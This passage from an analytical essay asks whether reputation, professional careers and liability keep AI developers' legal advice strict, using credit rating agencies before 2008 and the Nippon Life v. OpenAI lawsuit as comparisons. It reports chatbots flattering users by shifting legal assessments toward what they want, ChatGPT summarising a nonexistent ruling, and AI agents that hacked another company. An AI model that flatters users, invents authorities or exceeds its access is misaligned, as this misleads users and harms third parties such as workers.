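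The managers in the theory imitate one another deliberately, but models can end up alike without any copying because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the original model, showed that managers generally still have a reason to follow others even when able managers' information isn't correlated in a way that leads them to make the same mistakes. Developers might therefore stay close to the industry's usual answer even if Jo and colleagues are right that the measured overlap is partly an illusion.

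Sharing an error with rivals protects a developer's reputation mainly among customers who can judge a model only by comparing it with other models. Those customers may take the shared error as a sign that the question was hard. An employment lawyer who reads five lenient answers can check them against the law, so she doesn't excuse them for that reason.

### Few places to go

A developer with a damaged reputation loses customers only if they can go somewhere better, and they have few large alternatives. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives shares of web visits to the seven largest chatbots in October. ChatGPT had 56.6%, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%, so three companies received 93% of the visits. These figures leave out people who use models through other software, as many firms do.

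People do switch chatbots. ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% (Fortune, 2026). A company that can lose that much market share in a year has reason to care what customers think of it. But EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* attributes much of the change to rivals that can offer their assistants through search engines, office software and operating systems, which is no sign that customers wanted stricter advice.

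A customer who wants stricter advice gains from switching only if a rival model is stricter. If all the leading models are lenient 3% of the time, switching between them won't make lenient advice less frequent. And if they are lenient about the same plans, the customer may never see a conflicting answer that would prompt a switch.

In the earlier calculation, strictness was worth $1.75 per judgment to a developer that would lose 1% of its value if its lenient policy came to light. If customers found the rivals no better, and the developer therefore lost only 0.2%, strictness would be worth 35 cents per judgment. The policy would probably also be less likely to come to light, since fewer second opinions would contradict the model.

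This leaves an opening for a visibly stricter developer. Banks and insurers might pay for a model that catches what other models miss, especially if an independent tester could confirm that it does. The size of that market depends on how many customers want advice that may go against their plans.

### Human checks and quick corrections

Errors that models share do less damage if people don't adopt them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that users of the forecasting website Metaculus had adopted them. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 of the site's questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the human forecasts moved towards the models' answers. But movement towards the truth accounted for this, and any remaining influence of the models was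 too small to distinguish from zero.

The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so its result doesn't rule one out. Its forecasters were also unusually hard to mislead, because they were much more accurate than the models and, unlike the parcel company's manager, had a record to protect.

Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters were overconfident about much the same subjects as the models later were. We would expect this if the models had learned these biases from human writing, but the comparison covers only five subjects, so it is weak evidence. Many people believe, for example, that a signed agreement is enough to make someone a contractor. A model that learned this from them would give the manager an answer that also sounds right to his colleagues, so they would have no reason to question it.

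Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that relying on a single algorithm is less harmful than its critics suppose. In their main example, 100 applicants compete for 90 jobs, so ten go without work whether employers all use the same algorithm or different ones. That argument doesn't carry over to vetting judgments, because a model can clear any number of plans. If it is wrong about parcel drivers, it can clear every parcel company's plan.

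The argument that a fault in a single algorithm may be easier to find and remove than faults scattered among many also applies to AI advice. Suppose a thousand companies get the same lenient answer from one model, and each answer has a one in 10,000 chance of becoming public. There is then about a 10% chance that at least one does. The chance would be the same if a thousand law firms each made a different mistake, but exposing one firm's mistake would do nothing about the other 999. Once the model's mistake is exposed, the developer can correct it for everyone who asks from then on. It could even warn the companies that had already asked, though that would also advertise the mistake.

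A correction can also spread to other developers. Once a newspaper has printed the question, anyone can put it to every other chatbot within minutes, and no developer wants to be the last to fix its answer. This is an advantage over human advisers, but it depends on somebody noticing the first mistake, which is less likely when all the models give the same answer. Developers might also correct only the answer to the printed question, and their models could still approve the same arrangement for cleaners and hairdressers.

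## Credit rating agencies as an earlier test

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the credit rating industry also consisted of a few large companies that issued judgments in bulk and made much the same mistakes. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrowers are to repay, and AAA is the top grade. Bond issuers usually pay for the ratings, which investors read for free. When critics pointed to the conflict of interest, the agencies gave the usual answer, that no client was worth damaging their reputation for.

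Hunt (2009) reports in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* that Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch accounted for 98% of outstanding ratings from agencies that the American securities regulator recognised. Standard & Poor's alone maintained about 1.25 million ratings. Each agency rated everything under one name, from the debt of Johnson & Johnson to bundles of home loans, and used statistical models for the complicated products. *Ratings Reform* (2011) lists the agencies' "virtual immunity from liability" among the reasons they had too little incentive to get ratings right.

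The agencies even had the premium that Klein and Leffler thought necessary for honesty. By 2008, Moody's operating profit had been more than half of its revenue for six years. High profits and a famous name still did not keep the agencies strict, which suggests that they are not enough to discipline an adviser.

### How one assumption spread through thousands of ratings

The worst failures were in structured products, which turn many loans into a few bonds. A lender sells a pool of mortgages to a company set up for the purpose, and that company sells investors claims on the repayments, in layers called tranches. If borrowers default, the junior tranche absorbs the losses first, and the senior tranche loses nothing until the tranches below it have been wiped out. The senior tranche pays the least interest, so the arranger wants it as large as possible. The agency has to judge how large it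 can be and still deserve a AAA rating.

The risk to the senior tranche of a mortgage pool depends on whether the mortgages default together. Suppose a pool has 100 equal mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and nothing is recovered from those that default. The senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.08%, or one in 1,200.

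Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that house prices fall nationwide. If they do, each mortgage has a 37% chance of default, and if they don't, each has a 7% chance. The average chance of default is still 10%, but the senior tranche now almost always loses money when prices fall, so its chance of a loss is about 10%, more than a hundred times as high as before.

Arrangers then applied the same method a second time. They bought middle tranches from many pools, bundled them into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) and divided it into new tranches. In the example, a tranche that loses money if more than 15 mortgages default has a 4% chance of loss when defaults are independent. If a CDO holds one such tranche from each of 100 pools, about four should then fail, so its senior tranche looks very safe. But if house prices fall nationally, all hundred fail at once.

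The agencies badly underestimated this risk. Reiss (2009) says in *Rating Agencies and Reputational Risk* that the agencies' sophisticated models seem to have rested on very simple assumptions, including that national house prices never fall from one year to the next. Because an agency used the same methods on deal after deal, the error affected all of them. Hunt adds that once one arranger had found a structure that earned the desired rating, others may have copied it. Investors got no warning from the grades because, as Cooley points out in a VoxEU column, grades don't separate risks that investors can spread from risks that hit everything together.

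By September 2007 Moody's had downgraded about $25 billion of the $460 billion of subprime mortgage securities (those backed by loans to riskier borrowers) that it had rated in 2006. By July 2008, according to figures Hunt cites, 200 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) with a face value of $220 billion had defaulted. They made up 36% of all CDOs built on American asset-backed securities. These figures overstate the payments missed by then, because a downgrade alone could put a CDO into default, but analysts expected the missed payments to follow.

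### Building trust and then spending it

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) formally modelled the agencies' defence in *Rating the raters*. They found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose an agency with a good name earns $100 million a year from honest work. It can honestly approve only one in three of the complex products issuers bring it, and issuers pay only for approvals. Approving everything for a year would therefore triple its income from complex products. Investors have a 10% chance of finding out, and if they do, the agency loses all its future business. If the agency values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, that business is worth $900 million, so the expected loss is $90 million.

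If the agency earns $30 million from complex products, inflating their ratings brings in an extra $60 million, and the agency does better by staying strict. If it earns $60 million from them, inflating the ratings brings in an extra $120 million and is worth the risk. The two choices are equally profitable when complex products provide 45% of the agency's income. The gain from inflating ratings grows only with income from complex products, while the possible loss includes income from everything the agency sells.

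Mathis and colleagues also show that when rating complex products becomes a major source of an agency's income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough. A better reputation can therefore lead to worse conduct, as it did for the AI agents that Gatta and colleagues modelled.

Suppose now that the agency rates only complex products and investors don't yet trust it much. It earns $20 million this year and, if it stays strict, will earn $20 million more each year until its income levels off at $100 million a year. Inflating ratings this year would bring in an extra $40 million but endanger future income worth about $800 million. The expected loss is $80 million, so the agency stays strict. Once investors trust it enough that it earns $100 million a year, inflating ratings would bring in an extra $200 million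 against an expected loss of $90 million, so the agency inflates them.

As evidence for their model, Mathis and colleagues report that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over eight years, other things being equal. The same rise could have happened if the agencies sincerely believed house prices couldn't fall, so it doesn't show whether the agencies were cynical or wrong.

*Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2010) presents a model in which ratings are likely to be less accurate in booms than in recessions. The effect is stronger if everyone expects conditions to return to normal, and can be weaker if conditions tend to last. By this reasoning, an AI developer that expects decades of growth has more reason to be careful than one that thinks the boom will end soon.

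### A good name in the wrong market

In these calculations, an agency loses all its business when investors catch it inflating ratings. Hunt thinks this is unrealistic. If the agency would lose only its complex business, the expected loss is 90% of one year's income from that business, while inflating ratings brings in an extra 200%. The agency would then inflate ratings no matter how much it earned from other business.

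Hunt's main point is that an agency has no reputation for rating a kind of product it has never rated before. Suppose a sound rating of a new product is worth $1,000 to an investor, and a bad one costs him $500 by leading him into a poor investment. If he thinks there is a 75% chance that the agency can rate the product well, the rating is worth $625 to him on average, so it is sensible for him to rely on it. An agency that knows it can't rate the product well can either collect fees until investors find out, or decline and collect nothing. It has no record with this product to lose, and if the product can't be sold without a rating, waiting won't earn it anything either.

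Even if some damage spread to an agency's older business, a new product with enough volume would still make the risk worthwhile. Worldwide CDO issuance rose from $157 billion in 2004 to $521 billion in 2006. In 2006, structured products brought in 54% of Moody's rating revenue and had provided two thirds of its growth since 2003.

The damage to Moody's reputation doesn't seem to have spread far beyond structured products. In the second quarter of 2008, its revenue from those products was 56% lower than a year earlier, but its revenue from rating American investment-grade bonds rose. Hunt thinks investors were being reasonable, because Moody's had rated Johnson & Johnson's bonds for nearly a century and its errors about subprime CDOs gave investors little reason to doubt those ratings.

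Moody's share price fell by 59% between February 2007 and July 2008. That is roughly what one might expect if investors thought its structured finance business was gone but the rest of the company would survive.

Hunt's argument also assumes that an agency knows when its ratings are poor. Emails quoted by Reiss are suggestive evidence for this. One employee wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", and another complained that understaffing made it hard to justify the fees. These emails show that some staff had doubts, but they are too few to show what whole agencies believed.

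### Which conditions an AI developer meets

An AI developer's income from other work disciplines it only if a scandal about its advice would put that income at risk. The developer probably earns far more from coding and general office work than from telling managers whether their plans are lawful, so it appears to easily meet the condition that Mathis and colleagues set. But coding customers may care as little about a scandal over advice as investors in Johnson & Johnson did about CDOs.

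The share of income that tempts a developer to be lenient may also be larger than it looks. Complex products matter here because customers can't easily judge their ratings. Users also can't easily judge much of what a chatbot tells them about health, money or business strategy. If a general tendency to agree with users makes all of these answers more popular, the developer gains from leniency on much more than legal questions.

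Hunt's argument fits developers fairly well. A model that starts reviewing contracts or running a payroll has no record in that work to lose. A rating agency had to decide to enter a new market, but a general chatbot will answer questions in fields its developer has never considered, unless the developer trains it to decline. The earlier scaling calculation also showed that the gain from leniency grows with every answer while the possible loss is capped, so high volume tempts developers as it did the agencies.

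### When fear for one's name makes ratings worse

An adviser can care too little about its reputation, but *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry* (Mariano, 2012) shows that caring about it can also distort ratings, even without bribes or conflicts of interest. In the model, a rating agency combines public information about a project with its own information, which is either precise or noisy. The agency knows which, but outsiders don't, and it wants them to think its information is precise.

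A monopoly rating agency with noisy information may ignore what it has learned and give the rating everyone expects. It may even give a bad rating when all the evidence is mildly favourable. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of being good. A good project always succeeds with a good rating, but a bad rating raises its borrowing costs so much that it succeeds only 30% of the time. A bad project always fails. A good rating will look wrong 45% of the time, and a bad rating only 16.5% of the time, because most good projects that get a bad rating fail, which makes the rating look correct.

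A developer that worried mainly about public embarrassment could make its model too strict for the same reason. If the model wrongly tells the parcel company that a lawful plan is illegal and the company drops it, nobody finds out that the answer was wrong. Fear of embarrassment would at least push against leniency, but it wouldn't make the answers more accurate.

Competition changes the distortion but doesn't remove it. An agency with rivals has to look better informed than they are, so it contradicts the public information more often. It may also give more good ratings, because a bad one could lead the issuer to bring in a second agency, which might turn out to be right. Chatbots are in much the same position. A manager is probably more likely to try another chatbot after hearing "no" than after hearing "yes", so a strict answer exposes a model to comparison with its rivals more often than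 a lenient one does.

The best-known evidence on competition comes from Becker and Milbourn's *Reputation and competition* (2008) and their later work. They used the market share of Fitch, the smallest of the three agencies, to measure the competition facing the other two. According to Mariano, they found that more competition made ratings friendlier to issuers. Klein and Leffler's theory would predict this, since competition reduces the future profits that a firm protects by being honest. Adding more AI developers may therefore not help much, because although dissatisfied customers would have somewhere else to go, each developer would have less to lose.

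### The case that reputation worked

Cole and Cooley (2014) dispute that the agencies' record counts against reputation. In *Rating Agencies*, they argue that reputation can keep ratings sound even when issuers pay for them, and that regulators were the main source of the trouble. The paper discloses that Cooley had served on a Standard & Poor's board and was a consultant to the company.

In their model an agency charges a fee c for a rating that costs e to produce honestly, and it values each period at β times the one before. An honest agency earns c − e in every period. A dishonest one saves the cost by making up its ratings, earns c once and then loses its customers. Honesty is better if

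(c − e) / (1 − β) > c.

If the fee is $100, the cost is $60 and β is 0.95, the honest stream is worth $800 and cheating brings in $100. Honesty is the better choice until the cost reaches $95. This is a comfortable margin, but the model assumes that everybody learns the true quality of every borrower at the end of each period. It therefore leaves out the difficulty of judging quality, which matters most for AI advice.

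Cole and Cooley attribute the crisis to the growing number of rules that American regulators had tied to ratings since 1931. Banks, pension funds and money market funds could hold certain assets only if they were rated highly enough. A fund manager who wanted higher returns under such a rule was better off if a risky bond was rated AAA than if it was rated accurately. Inflated ratings therefore suited buyers as well as sellers, and would have done so whoever paid for the ratings. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, agencies generally publish informative ratings, but if the regulatory advantage of a high grade is large enough, they may stop gathering information and sell inflated grades.

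This account gives some reason to be more hopeful about AI. A company usually can't escape a penalty by showing that a chatbot approved its plan, so it has less reason to want an approval it knows is worthless. That could change if regulators or insurers began to accept an AI model's review as proof that a company had been careful. Managers would then want the approval for their records even if they knew it was worthless, just as fund managers wanted AAA ratings.

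But Cole and Cooley concede that the agencies seem to have lost reputation only for the mortgage securities they got wrong, and that the trade-off was "tilted sharply in favor of deviating". In a later version, *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2023) conclude that reputation seems to have been enough to produce accurate ratings for the bulk of the agencies' work. Reputation may have protected millions of ordinary bond ratings, where poor work would soon show, but failed for the complex products, where poor work took longer to show.

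The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends charging issuers for ratings, notes that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. The agencies therefore got the order broadly right. But they had also told investors that a grade meant much the same thing for a CDO as for a corporate bond, which ranking CDOs correctly doesn't establish.

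### What the agencies lost after 2008

The agencies lost a great deal of business in the crisis, mostly because the market for structured products collapsed. CDO issuance fell to $56 billion in 2008, about a ninth of its 2006 level. Investors who had lost faith in the ratings of these products stopped buying them instead of switching to a more careful agency, and no such agency of comparable size existed.

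The industry's structure barely changed. Cole and Cooley wrote in 2023 that some new agencies had entered but that a few firms still dominated. Moody's revenue was back above its 2007 level by 2011. Shared blame probably helped the large agencies, since none of them could claim to have got subprime mortgages right.

The agencies also kept working on complicated products. The Manhattan Institute wrote in 2009 that they were already helping to design deals that repackaged poorly performing mortgage debt. A managing director who had just left Moody's alleged that the company had knowingly continued to inflate some ratings that year, which Moody's denied.

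The recovery doesn't prove that investors forgave the agencies, because many had to keep using ratings that rules and private contracts referred to. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American reform law passed after the crisis, set out to remove that dependence only slowly. An AI developer's customers have no such obligation and could leave more easily. But the agencies' experience suggests that a company can make a disastrous series of judgments in one field and keep its customers in the others.

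### Ratings eventually meet a test

The agencies' failure came to light because ratings are public and it is clear whether a borrower has paid. Anyone could list the securities that had been AAA in 2006 and count how many had defaulted by 2008. The error became clear only when house prices fell, and by then the damage was enormous.

The parcel company's plan may never be tested, because the chatbot's answer is private and an inspector may never visit. Hunt observes that a reputation for quality has no meaning if customers can never tell good work from bad, even afterwards. He is answering people who excuse bad ratings as bad luck, but his point applies more strongly to advice that nobody checks.

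Most AI advice is never checked, which also limits what reformers can borrow from finance. Hunt proposes that a rating agency should hand back its profits from new products whose ratings turn out to be poor, unless it warned investors at the time. The rule works because defaults eventually show which ratings were poor. For AI advice, it would cover only the few answers that somebody later investigates.

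Outsiders can test AI systems repeatedly, as described earlier, which is one advantage they lacked with the rating agencies. An investor who doubted Moody's in 2005 couldn't send it a thousand invented mortgage pools to see which ones it would rate AAA.

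## No career, licence or personal liability behind the judgment

Some rating agency employees put their doubts about the ratings in emails. They had their own reputations and careers to protect, and such a personal stake can keep an adviser strict even when the firm would gain from leniency. Nobody's career or licence is at stake when the parcel company gets an answer from an AI model that contractor status should be fine.

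### How a career keeps an adviser careful

Economists use the term career concerns for the motive to do good work now because it affects one's future pay. Holmström (1999) gave the standard account in *Managerial Incentive Problems*. In his model, a person's results each year are the sum of ability, effort and luck. Nobody, including the person, knows the ability exactly, and only the person sees the effort. Employers pay in advance what they expect the person to produce, judging by past results. There is no bonus for a good year, so someone who cared only about this year's pay would make no effort.

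Extra effort can raise a worker's future pay because employers take good results as a sign of ability. Suppose an employer's first impression of a new lawyer counts for as much as one year's results. If she works harder in her first year and produces $1,000 more, her pay rises by $500 in the second year, $333 in the third and $250 in the fourth, as the employer averages over more years of results. Over a 40-year career, she earns about $3,280 more, ignoring interest. The same extra work in her thirtieth year earns her about $280, and in her last year it earns her nothing.

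Employers know that new lawyers work hard and allow for it, so a new lawyer's effort doesn't make them overestimate her ability. But if she relaxed, she would look less able than she is. Her motive to work hard weakens as her record grows, unless her ability keeps changing. In that case, employers learn less from old results, and she has to keep proving herself.

Career concerns motivate professionals to do well on whatever observers can see. A lawyer has reason to be careful if future clients will hear that she cleared a plan that later collapsed, but the same motive makes her lenient if they will hear only that she is easy to deal with.

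A lawyer also has a licence, a job and savings to lose. In the earlier example, a favourable opinion brought a law firm $50,000, and a 0.1% chance of exposure gave it an expected loss of only $20,000, so the firm profited by being lenient. Suppose the partner who signs the opinion receives $5,000 of the fee, and exposure would end a career worth another $6 million to her. At the same 0.1% chance, her expected loss is $6,000, so she refuses to sign, although the firm would have gained.

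That margin is small. Regulators mostly discipline lawyers who neglect clients or take their money, and rarely those who read employment law too generously. If being exposed ended her career only one time in ten, her expected loss would be $600 and she would sign. Some partners have more to lose by refusing than their firm does. Arthur Andersen's lead partner on the Enron audit, for example, worked mainly for that one client. A personal stake gives the firm a second person who might refuse, though that person sometimes agrees.

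### Discretion without a licence

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, compares Claude to an experienced senior professional whom people trust to use judgment rather than a checklist. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, published by the Integrity Institute, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object that skill is only part of why people give professionals this discretion. Clients can also sue a professional, an employer can fire her and a licensing body can strike her off. They argue that Claude gets the discretion without any of the accountability that justifies it.

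This objection combines a claim about behaviour with a claim about who deserves trust. Tests could in principle show whether Claude behaves worse than a lawyer, and a model that proved stricter than most lawyers would harm the drivers less, even without a licence. But good test results wouldn't give the drivers anyone to hold responsible when the model got their case wrong. Wimmer and colleagues add that saying Claude "decided" on an answer draws attention away from the company that built, trained and deployed it.

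*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) reaches a similar conclusion from American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, called principals. A human agent owes the principal loyalty, care, disclosure and obedience to lawful instructions. An agent who commits a wrong against an outsider is personally liable, even if the principal ordered it. These rules work because people want to keep their income, property and freedom. An AI agent has none of these, so penalties on the agent itself have no deterrent effect.

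They also point out that no profession has settled what a careful AI agent would do. To judge a lawyer, courts can draw on licensing exams, past malpractice rulings and other lawyers' judgment. Benchmarks rank models but don't show which mistakes a court should excuse. This gap seems less serious for vetting judgments than for agents in general, because a court could ask what a careful lawyer would have told the parcel company.

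Finding the responsible party can also be hard. If the manager had asked an assistant built into payroll software, one company might have trained the model, a second might run it, and a third might have written the instructions for it to be encouraging. As Cheong and colleagues note, the same bad answer could come from poor testing, a risk someone knowingly took or a deliberate compromise, and outsiders usually can't tell which. They doubt that courts could simply treat the developer like an employer who is liable for what its staff do. That doctrine depends on whether an employee was acting within the scope of the job, and the usual signs that someone wasn't, such as drunkenness or a private motive, don't apply to software.

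*How to Count AIs* distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties an AI's action to a human who made or used the AI, from "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into separate, lasting units with stable goals. Thin identification is often easy for an ordinary chatbot, since the developer's name is on the screen. Thick identification is much harder because AIs can copy, split and merge. A lawyer who signs an opinion is still the same person if she loses her licence three months later, whereas a model that gives advice runs as many copies at once, and a new version may have replaced them all by then.

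The article's solution is the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The AIs in control would need its property to pursue their goals, so according to the article they should respond to the threat of damages. That would give an AI adviser something like a career. But it would only work for AIs with goals that money helps them achieve, and the human owners could keep an A-corp so poor that it had little to lose. It also would not affect today's chatbots, whose fees go to the developer.

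### Whether training can replace a career

A developer could reply that a model doesn't need a career. Career concerns make self-interested people careful indirectly, while a developer can train a model directly to be strict. The model has no income or promotion at stake, so it lacks the Enron auditor's reason to please a big client. A single correction can also reach every copy of the model.

This is a real advantage, but it covers only the faults that the developer sees and chooses to fix. Training depends on what the developer measures, whereas a lawyer's reputation draws on what clients, courts and colleagues learn about her over many years. If the developer mainly measures whether users liked the answer, more training can make the model more lenient.

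Training also doesn't add a second person who might refuse. Suppose a law firm's policies would stop six out of ten unlawful plans, and its partners' fear for their own careers would stop half of the rest, for a total of eight. The company that decides how strict a model should be also gains if the model is lenient. If that company is content to stop six plans in ten, training adds no independent check to stop the other two.

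A model may become lenient even if its developer never decided that it should. A commentary on *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* from Stanford Law School describes how a conversation can drift that way in four stages. The model first explains the law in light of the user's facts, then applies it to her case, then changes its assessment because of the answer she wants, and finally recommends action or drafts a document. Sycophancy enters at the third stage. Each reply may look like a small and reasonable step from the one before.

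The commentary recommends a test before deployment that resembles the paired tests described earlier. In this test, the tester also changes a fact that should matter, such as whether the user ever signed the release, to check that the answer changes.

Once a developer has seen its model fail such a test, leaving the model unchanged is a choice. A cynical developer might prefer not to test, because a known fault is harder to defend in court. Negligence law partly addresses this, since courts ask what a careful company would have found out. If a test costs $70,000, the invented figure used earlier, a large developer could hardly claim that it was too expensive.

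Developers also have practical remedies besides more training. The Stanford commentary proposes that a chatbot should slow down before making an individual recommendation or drafting something for a user to sign or file. It would ask for missing facts, separate what the user claims from what the record shows, and raise the arguments on the other side. If it learned of a deadline, a possible criminal charge, a final judgment against the user, or that the user already had a lawyer, it would stop and send the user to a lawyer. The parcel company's manager would at least have to say whether the drivers may work for anyone else, which a competent employment lawyer would ask early on.

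### Executives and engineers

Even if the model has no personal stake, someone at the developer may. Several recent lawsuits name Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. Fortune (2025) describes one over a murder and suicide in Connecticut, which alleges that he "personally overrode safety objections". Florida sued him and the company in June 2026, and the state Attorney General's complaint alleges that he personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies. Texas followed in October, and Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, calls the state's attempt to hold him personally liable unusual.

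These are allegations, and they concern deaths, children's safety and misleading claims about safeguards. A slightly generous view of contractor status is very different from any of them. Even an executive who loses such a case may not pay personally. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, allows a company to cover much of what its executives owe if they acted in good faith, and companies commonly buy insurance for this.

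Shares give executives a much larger stake than lawsuits do. A founder who owns 2% of a company worth $1.75 trillion loses $350 million if a scandal takes 1% off its value. But the founder also gets 2% of whatever the company gains from leniency. Shares therefore make the founder weigh leniency the same way the company does. They don't provide the independent reason for caution that a partner has when she would lose her licence while the firm kept most of the fee.

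Engineers are even further removed from the answer. Hundreds of people may have helped train the model, but none of them needed a licence or read what it told the manager. Their careers depend on what colleagues and rival employers notice, and a popular model is more likely to be noticed than a strict one.

Other industries have addressed this by attaching a person's name to the work. Since the Enron scandal, American law has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts, and audit firms must disclose which partner led each audit. A developer could likewise name an executive to vouch for a model's leniency rate before release, though the signature would be a deterrent only if somebody later checked the rate.

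### Terms that leave the risk with the user

Where reputation and careers provide too little discipline, the law can make the developer pay for the harm, but the terms that users accept make this harder. The consumer terms of the four leading chatbots leave the risk of relying on an answer with the user. Greenwood found that none of them commits the developer to a duty of loyalty or care, and that paying for a better tier generally doesn't change this. OpenAI's business agreement states that the company and its customer are not each other's agents.

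The terms also limit what a user can recover. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped its total liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater. For a subscriber who had paid $20 a month all year, the cap was $240.

Suppose a court decides that the parcel company's 200 drivers are employees, and the company owes each of them $2,000. If a law firm had wrongly approved the arrangement, the company could pay the drivers $400,000 and then sue the firm for malpractice. The firm's insurer would probably pay, and would charge the firm more the next year. The firm would therefore bear part of the drivers' loss, even though it never dealt with them. If the company had instead relied on a chatbot under those terms, it might recover $240.

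Developers don't have to write their contracts this way. Greenwood notes that companies selling software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because the firm might otherwise lose attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer out of court. He suggests that AI companies could sell the same commitment to any customer who will pay for it. A developer that accepted liability for lenient answers would also give customers some indication of how often it expected to give such answers.

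The lack of a professional relationship makes leniency easier to expose in one respect. In *United States v. Heppner*, a 2026 case that Greenwood discusses, a federal court held that privilege didn't cover material a defendant had produced on his own initiative with the public version of Claude. Drivers who sue the parcel company might therefore obtain the manager's chat, though they could never have obtained a lawyer's letter. But they would first have to suspect that the chat existed. Courts have also protected some other material that people prepared with AI for litigation.

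### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The insurer's lawsuit mentioned earlier is the fullest test so far of whether an outsider can make a developer pay damages for its AI system's legal advice. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed the complaint in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March. According to the complaint, the company stopped paying Graciela Dela Torre's disability benefits in 2021, she sued, and they settled in January 2024. She gave up all further claims, and the court dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she couldn't bring it again.

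In January 2025, about two weeks after ChatGPT agreed that her lawyer had gaslit her, she filed a motion to reopen the case. ChatGPT wrote the motion, according to the complaint. The court rejected it three weeks later because second thoughts were no reason to reopen a settled case. She then used ChatGPT to add the insurer to a lawsuit she had begun against two other companies. In that case alone, according to the complaint, she filed 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the court to accept some fact as established. One filing cited a ruling that doesn't exist, and ChatGPT summarised the ruling when the insurer asked about it.

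The insurer claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court process and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs, an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois, and $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the harm done.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) quotes its argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with whatever tools she liked, that the judge in her case could deal with bad arguments, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. The company also argued that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge and intent that two of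 the claims require.

The insurer answers that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tool. It argues that OpenAI showed its intent by training the model to keep users engaged, and knew of the conversations through its monitoring systems. Kalish reports that the insurer has also pointed the court to OpenAI's own description of AI agents that hacked another company, which portrayed them as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as knowing certain facts. He thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in praising ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers while denying that it gives legal advice. The case was still pending in October 2026.

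The insurer may have chosen an awkward law. Kalish considers the obvious fit to be a 1917 Illinois statute that forbids corporations to provide legal services, but the complaint relies on an older one written for unlicensed individuals. In *The practice nobody licensed*, Mixon (2026) asks more broadly who is responsible when AI practises law without a licence, and worries about what becomes of the profession if nobody is.

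Even a complete victory would do little for people like the drivers, because a licensing law prohibits advice rather than making it stricter. If OpenAI had to refuse every question about a user's own legal position, users would lose careful answers as well as lenient ones, and people who can't afford a lawyer would lose the most. According to the Stanford commentary, a court also probably couldn't administer such an order, because a judge would have to specify which answers the system must refuse and how to measure compliance.

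According to the complaint, OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Under those terms, the user is in breach whenever the model gives such advice. Yet OpenAI's report on AI at work, published the following spring, listed legal and compliance help among the things AI now offers small firms.

### When the only loss is money

Damages have a great advantage over reputation because they increase with every successful claim, while the loss from a scandal is capped. They would also be hard for a developer to ignore, because it gains so little from each answer. If a lenient answer earns the developer $50 and costs the drivers $400,000, paying for their loss would deter leniency whenever the chance of a successful claim was above one in 8,000.

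Punitive damages could make up for a lower chance of having to pay. In 2003, the US Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so the insurer's demand for 33 times its costs is probably more than a court would allow. If punitive damages were nine times the drivers' loss, the developer would owe $4 million. A one in 80,000 chance of paying that would be enough.

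But this assumes that the drivers have a claim against the developer, and they probably don't. Courts have long hesitated to make advisers pay outsiders who lose only money. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case of 1931, Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that careless auditors would otherwise owe unlimited sums to an unlimited number of people. The drivers couldn't easily have sued the company's lawyer either, so it matters a lot whether the company itself can recover from its adviser.

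Product liability, which makes the maker of a defective product pay even without proof of carelessness, has much the same gap. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts may presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Cheong and colleagues describe this as a good way to help people who can't see inside an AI system. A company can't use its user terms to avoid liability under the directive.

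The parcel drivers nevertheless have no claim under the directive. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but its preamble says that purely economic loss is not enough. The drivers' missing sick pay and the company's tax bill are both purely economic losses. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over careless uses of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

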